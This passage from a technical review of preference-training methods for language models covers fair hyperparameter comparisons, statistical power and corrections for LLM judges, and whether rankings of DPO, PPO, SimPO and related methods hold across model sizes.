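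A method that works at many settings is valuable to a developer who can do only a few runs. If one setting in ten works well, five random tries have a 41% chance of finding a good one. If one in three does, the chance is 87%. It is therefore useful to report the spread of results across settings as well as the best result.

### Comparing whole curves

Suppose two methods have the same win rate at any given KL divergence, with 55% at a divergence of 5, 62% at 15 and 56% at 40. After one epoch of training with the same β, method A ends at a divergence of 15 and method B at 40. A's final checkpoint has a win rate six points higher than B's, although B also reached 62% earlier in its run. Plotting win rate against KL divergence for many checkpoints and several values of β would show that the methods are equally good.

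*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several losses, including those of DPO and IPO, on summarization. It tested each loss with a range of β values and two learning rates, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model judged a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The losses reached similar peak performance at similar KL divergences. But IPO's squared loss peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10, so a test at any single β would have found differences that mostly disappear when each loss is tuned.

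Curves can also show a real difference between methods. Tang and colleagues found that online training, which uses the policy's own answers, generally gave higher win rates than training on stored pairs at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. They searched over settings for the stored-pair runs but used one fixed configuration for the online runs, so unequal tuning can't explain the online advantage.

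When methods are compared by plotting reward against divergence, the horizontal axis has to measure the same thing for every method. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against KL divergence for a range of β values, but for its own method it uses a blend of two divergences on that axis. If the other methods' points show ordinary KL divergence, the curves aren't directly comparable.

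Best-of-N has a similar problem because the usual formula can overstate its divergence. In Beirami and colleagues' two-answer example, best-of-N's win rate approaches 75%, but the formula makes the method look much less efficient than it is.

Users don't care about KL divergence itself, even when it is measured accurately, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain. Comparing methods along a curve is safer than comparing single checkpoints, but the comparison should still include peak scores and computing time.

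### A large test with equal sweeps

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) applied equal tuning on a large scale. They say their study covers 17 algorithms, although the results table lists 18. The work took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips.

Every policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained for its task, either TL;DR summarization or HH-RLHF conversation. A reward model of the same size supplied the training signal. A second set of TL;DR runs replaced the reward model with a simple rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

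The researchers tuned three settings for each algorithm and tried three values of each setting, for 27 combinations. All the algorithms shared two settings, the learning rate and the weight of the KL term, and the researchers chose the third after consulting the methods' authors. They picked the best runs by reward and ROUGE, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare the policies' answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. Picking runs by win rate would have been risky because, with 200 prompts, the best of 27 equally good runs would score about seven points too high by luck if their errors were independent.

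| Algorithm | Win rate over SFT, TL;DR | Win rate over SFT, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler relative of PPO that raises the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the reward expected for that prompt from each answer's reward. Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several sampled answers.

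Spangher and colleagues ranked GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, DPO, IPO and best-of-N near the top, but only the first three did well on both tasks. On HH-RLHF, IPO was no better than the SFT model. Each win rate has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the order within the leading group means little. The DPO result applies only to an online version that collected new preferences during training.

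The sweeps were equal in size but may not have been equally useful. The third setting tuned for PPO was the sampling temperature, whereas batch size and advantage normalisation had made most of the difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments. On TL;DR with the reward model, 12 of the 16 algorithms with published settings did best at the lowest learning rate tried. A lower rate might have been better and might have changed the ranking.

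Some policies also collapsed into repetitive output, and one "summary" just repeated the fragment "increa" over and over. Spangher and colleagues warn that such outputs sometimes received artificially high rewards. All their policies had 2 billion parameters, so the ranking may not apply to larger models.

### How many prompts a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of prompts needed to distinguish a win rate p from 50% follows from a standard formula, which *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses for a related problem:

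$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

For a win rate of 60%, n is about 194, close to the 200 prompts that Spangher and colleagues used. However, this assumes a perfect judge, and they found that theirs was right only 70% of the time. If such a judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions, then in every 100 comparisons it correctly reports 42 of the 60 real wins and wrongly reports 12 of the 40 losses as wins, so the observed win rate is 54%.

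| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate when the true rate is 60% | Prompts needed for 80% power | Power with 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 190 | 81% |
| 80% | 56% | 540 | 40% |
| 70% | 54% | 1,220 | 20% |

The judge's errors shrink the measured lead over 50% from ten points to four. Detecting the smaller lead takes about six times as many prompts, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead.

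These figures can't simply be used to work back from Spangher and colleagues' reported win rates to the true ones. A judge with 70% accuracy and balanced errors would give a policy that won every comparison a win rate of only 70% on average, so GRPO's 75% and the several scores of 69% would imply nearly perfect policies. More likely, the judge was more accurate than usual on these pairs, or its mistakes favoured the trained policies.

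For code, where both methods attempt the same problems, the statistical test should use the difference between their results on each problem. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of problems needed as (2.8σ/δ)², where δ is the gap between the pass rates and σ is the standard deviation of the per-problem differences. Distinguishing pass rates of 65% and 60% takes about 1,030 problems if the two models' results correlate at 0.3.

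HumanEval has 164 problems. If two models each pass about 80% of them and their per-problem results have a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. Most of the HumanEval gains that papers report for DPO are smaller.

Several answers to one prompt, or several turns from one conversation, aren't independent tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such groups, so that treating them as independent doesn't make a result look more certain than it is.

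### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

More prompts reduce random error but not bias. If two methods are equally good but the judge slightly favours one method's style, it might prefer that method 52% of the time. A test with 200 prompts would seldom detect this false difference, but with 10,000 prompts it would be highly significant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge and people agree closely.

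One remedy is to have people label some of the comparisons and measure the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here p̂ is the observed win rate, q₁ is the judge's accuracy on real wins and q₀ is its accuracy on real losses. If both accuracies are 70%, an observed win rate of 54% gives a corrected rate of 0.24/0.4, or 60%.

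The correction is imprecise when the judge is weak, because dividing by 0.4 magnifies errors in the estimates. With 1,200 judged prompts and human labels on another 200, the margin of error in this example is about 17 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it. Its margin here would be about 6 points, so the judge adds very little. Arawjo advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is below 0.2, and considers one worthwhile at 0.4 or above. If the policies are closely matched and the judge's errors are balanced, these thresholds correspond to judge accuracies of about 72% and 82%.

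The judge must be calibrated on labeled answers from each model being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested Mistral Large as a judge of two models' biology answers. The judge's q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for guessing, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In these tests, reusing one model's calibration for both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

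### Many tests and several seeds

Suppose a laboratory compares 19 variants of DPO with the original, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the variant better. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Tests that share a baseline are not quite independent, because a baseline run that scores low by chance makes every variant look better. This dependence lowers the chance of any false winner but raises the chance of several at once.

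The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) made 19 comparisons, which lowered the threshold to 0.0026, so the best variant's lead of 4.1 points (p = 0.013) was not significant after correction. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Either correction should cover every comparison the laboratory ran, not only those it chose to report, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library, recommends.

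Stricter significance thresholds require more prompts. At a threshold of 0.0026, detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 370 prompts with a perfect judge and 2,310 with a judge that is right 70% of the time.

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise score for one trained policy, but training the same method again gives a different policy. The random seed determines the order of the data and, in online training, the sampled answers. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, as DPO's did in Li's experiment, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than three points about a third of the time. A single run of each method therefore can't establish a three-point advantage. A software fault can also make different seeds produce identical models, as happened in Li's early runs, so this is worth checking.

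### Tasks unlike the training data

One method can outperform another by learning patterns specific to one dataset. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit summaries and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

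| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

DPO leads GRPO by 27 points on Reddit posts, but the three preference methods are almost level on news articles. DPO still taught the model something that carried over to news, since its win rate there is 22 points above SFT's.

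The pattern depends on the model. With OLMo 3 7B, the gap between Reddit and news was only 1 point for DPO and 8 for GRPO, although DPO's win rate on Reddit was just 41%. The news test also covers only one direction of transfer.

A judge can miss problems when a model is tested in a new domain. Models trained on engineering questions seemed to do equally well on cooking questions, but some answered them in an engineering style. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, DPO's win rate on cooking fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

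Training on preference pairs made for the news articles, with a stronger model's summary as the chosen answer, raised DPO's win rate on news to 78.5%, but the summaries became repetitive. About 10% followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written summaries. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect this, so a test should also measure how much a policy's answers vary.

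### A protocol for a small laboratory

The following plan compares two methods on one model of up to about 8 billion parameters.

1. Before training, write down the main measure, the smallest difference that would matter and every comparison planned. Split the prompts into training, validation and test sets, and keep each conversation within one set.
2. Start both methods from the same SFT checkpoint and give them the same preference pairs. Allow each method 12 random combinations of learning rate, β (or its equivalent) and training length. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range for both methods and give each the same number of extra runs.
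3. Save checkpoints at 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the first epoch, and at the end of any later one. Plot win rate on the validation prompts against KL divergence, then choose one setting and one stopping point for each method.
4. Train each chosen version with five seeds and confirm that the resulting models differ.
5. Pair the policies by seed and have people compare their answers to 200 test prompts, 40 for each pair of policies, without seeing which method wrote which. At three to five minutes each, this takes 10 to 17 hours. It is enough to detect a 60% win rate if results vary little between seeds, so report the five win rates separately as well.
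6. Have an LLM judge compare answers to at least 1,000 more test prompts in both orders. Use the human labels to check its accuracy and correct its result, and drop the judge if it is right less than about 72% of the time.
7. Repeat the test on a task unlike the training data, and on about 1,000 programming problems if the method is meant to help with code. Sample 16 answers to each of 50 prompts to measure variety, and read some of them.
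8. Apply Holm's correction to all the planned comparisons. Publish the curves, the search ranges, the failed runs, the answer lengths, the confidence intervals and the GPU-hours.

The plan needs 17 training runs per method, or 34 in total. Li's study used about 240 runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and cost about $705, or roughly $3 a run. At that rate, the 34 runs would cost about $100, though larger datasets or online methods could cost many times more. The human comparisons may well be the largest expense.

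## Do results from small experiments hold for larger models?

A laboratory that follows this plan learns which of two methods works better on one model of up to about 8 billion parameters, but developers often want to train much larger models. Some of the best-known warnings about DPO come from much smaller experiments, on problems with only three or eight possible answers.

### What a toy problem can prove

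In the three-answer example by Xu and colleagues, the only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second, and the reference model never gives the third. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second answers, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The third answer's probability does not appear in this formula, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% minimises the loss just as well as one that always gives the first.

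PPO cannot produce the 10–90 policy because the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), which is zero for any answer that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues use this to complete a theorem that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

The last part of the theorem depends on the reference model giving one answer a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model instead gives the three answers 49%, 49% and 2%, the DPO loss keeps the same formula, so the 10–90 policy still minimises it, but PPO can now reach that policy too. The preference pair doesn't determine the third answer's score. With β = 0.1, the 10–90 split is optimal for PPO if the reward model scores the third answer 0.54 above the first and scores the second very low.

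More generally, DPO and the reward-model method have the same set of possible solutions if the reference model gives every answer some probability. Any policy π is then the best policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref), where an answer with zero probability under π has a score of minus infinity. If π minimises the DPO loss, this reward minimises the reward-model loss.

The example still shows that the DPO loss doesn't control answers outside the pairs. Without the exact zero, the methods differ in which solution they tend to find. If the reward model gave the third answer the same score as the first, PPO's best policy would choose the third only about 4% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps equally scored answers in the same proportions as in the reference model.

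Xu and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using a task with eight prompts and eight answers. Each prompt had one best answer, and the preference pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO roughly doubled the probability of one uncovered answer. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best answers. However, PPO can easily sample all eight answers many times, so the KL penalty affects each of them. A language model has far too many possible answers for PPO to sample them all.

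The three-answer toy problem disproves the general claim that any policy that minimises the DPO loss must be good. The argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it applies to large models too. No benchmark could prove this, because benchmarks only test the policies that particular training runs produce. But the toy problem can't show how often real training produces a bad policy that minimises the loss, or how bad the unseen answers would be.

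### A ranking that changed with size

Li tested whether the ranking of training methods depends on model size, using instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All runs used the same software and drew their training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs built from model-generated answers.

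The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

In Li's experiment, among the five methods that train on stored answers, SimPO rose from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, while SFT fell from best to worst. Li concludes that tests on models of 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict the ranking at 7 billion, and recommends SFT for the smallest models and SimPO from 7 billion up. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers, but it left Li's 3-billion-parameter model with a lower score than before training.

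GRPO, which trains on the policy's own new answers, also improved with model size. It was slightly behind most of the stored-answer methods at 0.5 billion parameters and ahead of all of them at 1.5 billion. Li attributes this to the larger model writing enough correct solutions to learn from. That explanation would also fit Xu and colleagues' results on APPS, where PPO's advantage grew with model size. Li did not run GRPO on the two largest models because each run needed two GPUs, so the experiment doesn't show whether its lead would have lasted.

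### How much of the reversal is formatting?

The scores above count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. Li also reports flexible scores, which count a correct number however the model presents it. The next table compares the two, using 1.5B and 3B results from before Li fixed a software fault, so some scores differ from those above.

| Training | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
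|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | – | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, SFT and DPO improved the model under strict scoring, but all three methods lowered its score by 19 to 22 percentage points under flexible scoring. The strict scores at this size mostly measure whether the model followed the format.

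At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under strict scoring but fourth under flexible scoring. Under flexible scoring, it trails DPO at both sizes, by about 7 points at 1.5 billion and 4 at 7 billion. Between those sizes, SimPO goes from 12.5 points behind SFT to 0.7 ahead under flexible scoring, and from 11.2 behind to 9.4 ahead under strict scoring. Formatting therefore accounts for about a third of SimPO's improvement relative to SFT under strict scoring, and for its entire lead over DPO at 7 billion.

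Flexible scoring also makes mistakes. SimPO's strict score at 7 billion parameters is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one. This suggests that the model often gave the right answer in the expected form but the flexible rule extracted a different number, perhaps from text that followed. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 85.8% to 85.0%, or 11 problems out of 1,319. SimPO caught up with DPO as the models grew, but it is unclear whether SimPO overtook it.

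### Fine-tuning, seeds and settings

Li trained every parameter of the smaller models but used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter model. To test whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and got similar scores, such as 18.4% and 18.0% for SFT. But these are strict scores, which at this size mostly reflect formatting, so they are weak evidence about LoRA's effect on mathematics at 7 billion parameters. The LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO also match those from the original full runs to two decimal places (18.04% and 6.90%), a surprising coincidence for two different training methods.

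The software fault made different seeds use the same order of training data. After fixing it, Li retrained the five stored-answer methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each, and their ranking did not change. DPO's score dropped from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%, and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, with individual SimPO runs between 36.9% and 41.1%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, while the other methods had one run each. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after the fix, so each of those scores in effect comes from a single run. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at that size is only 26 problems, which could easily be due to chance.

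SimPO's poor results at small sizes may also come from its settings, which Li did not tune separately for each size, rather than from the method. Its loss in this study was −log σ(0.1D − 0.5), where D is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. A pair reaches the required margin only when D is at least 5, which means that the chosen answer's tokens are typically at least about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Few pairs of fluent answers will differ that much. When Ahrabian and colleagues tuned both SimPO and DPO, the two methods performed almost equally well.

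### The DPO variants and the other tasks

Li compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, scored highest at 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction. SimPO scored 38.2% and was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO.

This is weak evidence that the other variants are equivalent to DPO. If a variant's scores vary across seeds as much as DPO's, it would need a true lead of seven or eight points to have an 80% chance of passing Li's corrected significance test. Li puts the smallest detectable difference at one point, which is far too low for five seeds. It is also unclear what the variation between seeds represents, because Li reports identical final training losses across seeds for 12 of the 20 methods, yet every method's test scores varied.

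The choice of method made almost no difference on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH could be due to chance.

On three tests of science questions and common sense, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. The range was still only 0.7 points at 7 billion parameters. Training on school mathematics was unlikely to change these skills, so the result doesn't show that the choice of method is unimportant when the preference data cover many subjects.

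Li ranks model size (about 50 points) far above the choice of loss function (about one point). But the 50 points mostly reflect how good the models were before preference training, not a benefit of that training. The one-point figure is also hard to reconcile with SimPO's 11.5-point drop, which shows that a poor loss function, or poor settings for it, can lower scores by more than one point.

### Training that hurt small models and helped large ones

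In 2022, Anthropic found that preference training affected small and large models differently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of questions about knowledge, common sense and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, preference training lowered the average score of small models and raised it at 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before preference training. They warned that work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions" about larger ones.

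They noted two possible causes besides size. The preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so its answers were more like those the largest policies would write. The prompts also listed the possible answers to each multiple-choice question, which helped large models, hurt small ones, and made some improvements with size look more sudden than they were.

The same pattern appeared in programming, even though the preference data contained very little code. After preference training, small models did worse on HumanEval and large ones did better. At 52 billion parameters, the pass rate improved for every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 100, so the gain did not come from sacrificing variety. However, a 52-billion-parameter model without preference training did slightly better than the trained one when its prompt included a few examples of good code. The preference training may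 therefore have taught the model to follow instructions rather than to program better.

The model size at which preference training starts to help can change. In 2022, the benefits appeared at about 13 billion parameters. Much smaller models now score higher on programming tests after preference training, probably because they start out more capable and learn from more suitable data.

### Repeating a recipe at 32 billion parameters and above

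*Olmo 3* (2025) provides the clearest comparison of preference training at two sizes. The Allen Institute for AI trained two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. For DPO, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one.

These pairs are based on delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) introduced the idea and tested it at 8 billion parameters. The Olmo team had found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made their model worse, but that the model could still learn from the contrast between those answers and worse ones.

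The table shows some of the scores before and after DPO:

| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |

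Across all 17 tests in *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the average score by 2.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.0 at 32 billion. The changes on individual tests were also similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sizes. DPO helped most with programming, competition mathematics and chat, and made both models worse at following precise instructions. The reinforcement learning that followed more than reversed that loss. Testing DPO only on the 7-billion-parameter model would have predicted its main effects at 32 billion well. The report doesn't compare DPO with another preference method at either size, so these results can't show whether a ranking of methods would hold at the larger size.

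The same pair of Qwen3 models was much less useful for a smaller policy. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training Qwen2 1.5B Instruct on answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised its average score on seven tests by only 0.17 points. A more varied preference dataset raised it by 3.18. Model size, the starting model, the prompts or the tests may explain the difference from Olmo 3, but the result shows that a method of building pairs can work well on large models and do almost nothing for a small one.

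A recipe can also fail on a different kind of model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used Olmo 3's preference data for a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The training software was still pushing the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, as is usual in earlier training, and this changed the main expert for 54% of tokens. When the team turned off this balancing, the figure fell to 5%, and DPO improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning.

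The largest example is *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied its training recipe for 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, including DPO, to a 405-billion-parameter model. Training took 256 GPUs, which limited how much the researchers could tune the settings. The 405-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 70-billion one, as a larger model should. The result therefore shows that the recipe still works at that size, but not that DPO is the best choice there.

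### Comparing methods at 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared several preference methods at 32 billion parameters and at smaller sizes. Several models answered each prompt, and a reward model picked a group of good answers and a group of bad ones. Ordinary DPO trained on one random pair per prompt. Four other methods used all the answers in both groups, including All-Pairs, which averages the DPO loss over every combination of a good answer and a bad one. All the preference methods also had an SFT term on the good answers.

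| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting SFT | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| More SFT on the good answers | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

The scores are averages over 13 tests for Gemma and 15 for the Olmo models. All five preference methods beat SFT on the good answers at every size, but All-Pairs had the lowest score of the five at 4 billion parameters and the highest at 7 and 32 billion. This change may not be due to size, because the smallest model is a Gemma and the other two are Olmo models. The top two methods ranked in the same order on both Olmo models, and every group method scored higher than DPO on both.

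The group methods have higher averages than DPO mainly because of mathematics. At 32 billion parameters, they beat DPO by 5 to 7 points in mathematics, but on the other tests only All-Pairs did better than DPO, and by just half a point. Leng and colleagues chose which version of each policy to report partly by its results in mathematics. They tried four values of β for the smaller models but only one at 32 billion, where they also halved the group size. As in *Tulu 3*, the largest models received the least tuning, so a method that is hard to tune may look worse at large sizes than it is.

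Some effects changed direction with model size, even within one model family. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17.5% to 25.4% but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 30.0% to 19.1%. All four group methods also raised the smaller model's score and lowered the larger one's.

Leng and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect All-Pairs to help. DPO's update on a random pair is a noisy estimate of the average update over all pairs. All-Pairs calculates that average directly, so its updates are the same on average and never noisier. This argument holds for models of any size, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the 4-billion-parameter results show.

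### Which findings have carried across sizes

The evidence that small-scale results hold for larger models is strongest for broad effects of a single method and weakest for rankings of several methods. Some rankings, such as Spangher and colleagues', cover only one model size.

| Finding | Sizes compared | Did it carry? |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO loss doesn't control answers outside the pairs | Any size, by proof | Yes, but the proof doesn't show how much harm results |
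| Win rates can fall while training continues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Yes, though less clearly for IPO on the largest model |
| DPO's main gains and losses on different tests | 7 and 32 billion, in *Olmo 3* | Yes, with the same recipe and model family |
| Training on pairs beats SFT on the good answers alone | 4, 7 and 32 billion, in Leng and colleagues' study | Yes there, but SFT led at 1.5 and 3 billion in Li's |
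| PPO's advantage over DPO on APPS | 7, 13 and 34 billion | Yes, and it was largest at 34 billion on the harder problems |
| Preference training lowers scores on standard tests | 13 million to 52 billion, in Anthropic's study | No, it raised them in the larger models |
| SimPO is worse than other preference methods | 0.5 to 7 billion, in Li's study | No, it was level with DPO or close behind at 7 billion |

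A small laboratory can check whether its results are likely to hold for larger models by repeating the comparison at two or three sizes of one model family. It should retune each method at each size and, for tasks with a required answer format, report both strict and flexible scores. If the gap between two methods shrinks or changes sign between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, there is little reason to expect it to hold at 70 billion. A steady gap is better evidence, but it can still change at larger sizes. SimPO ranked last on Li's three smallest models but not on the next size up.
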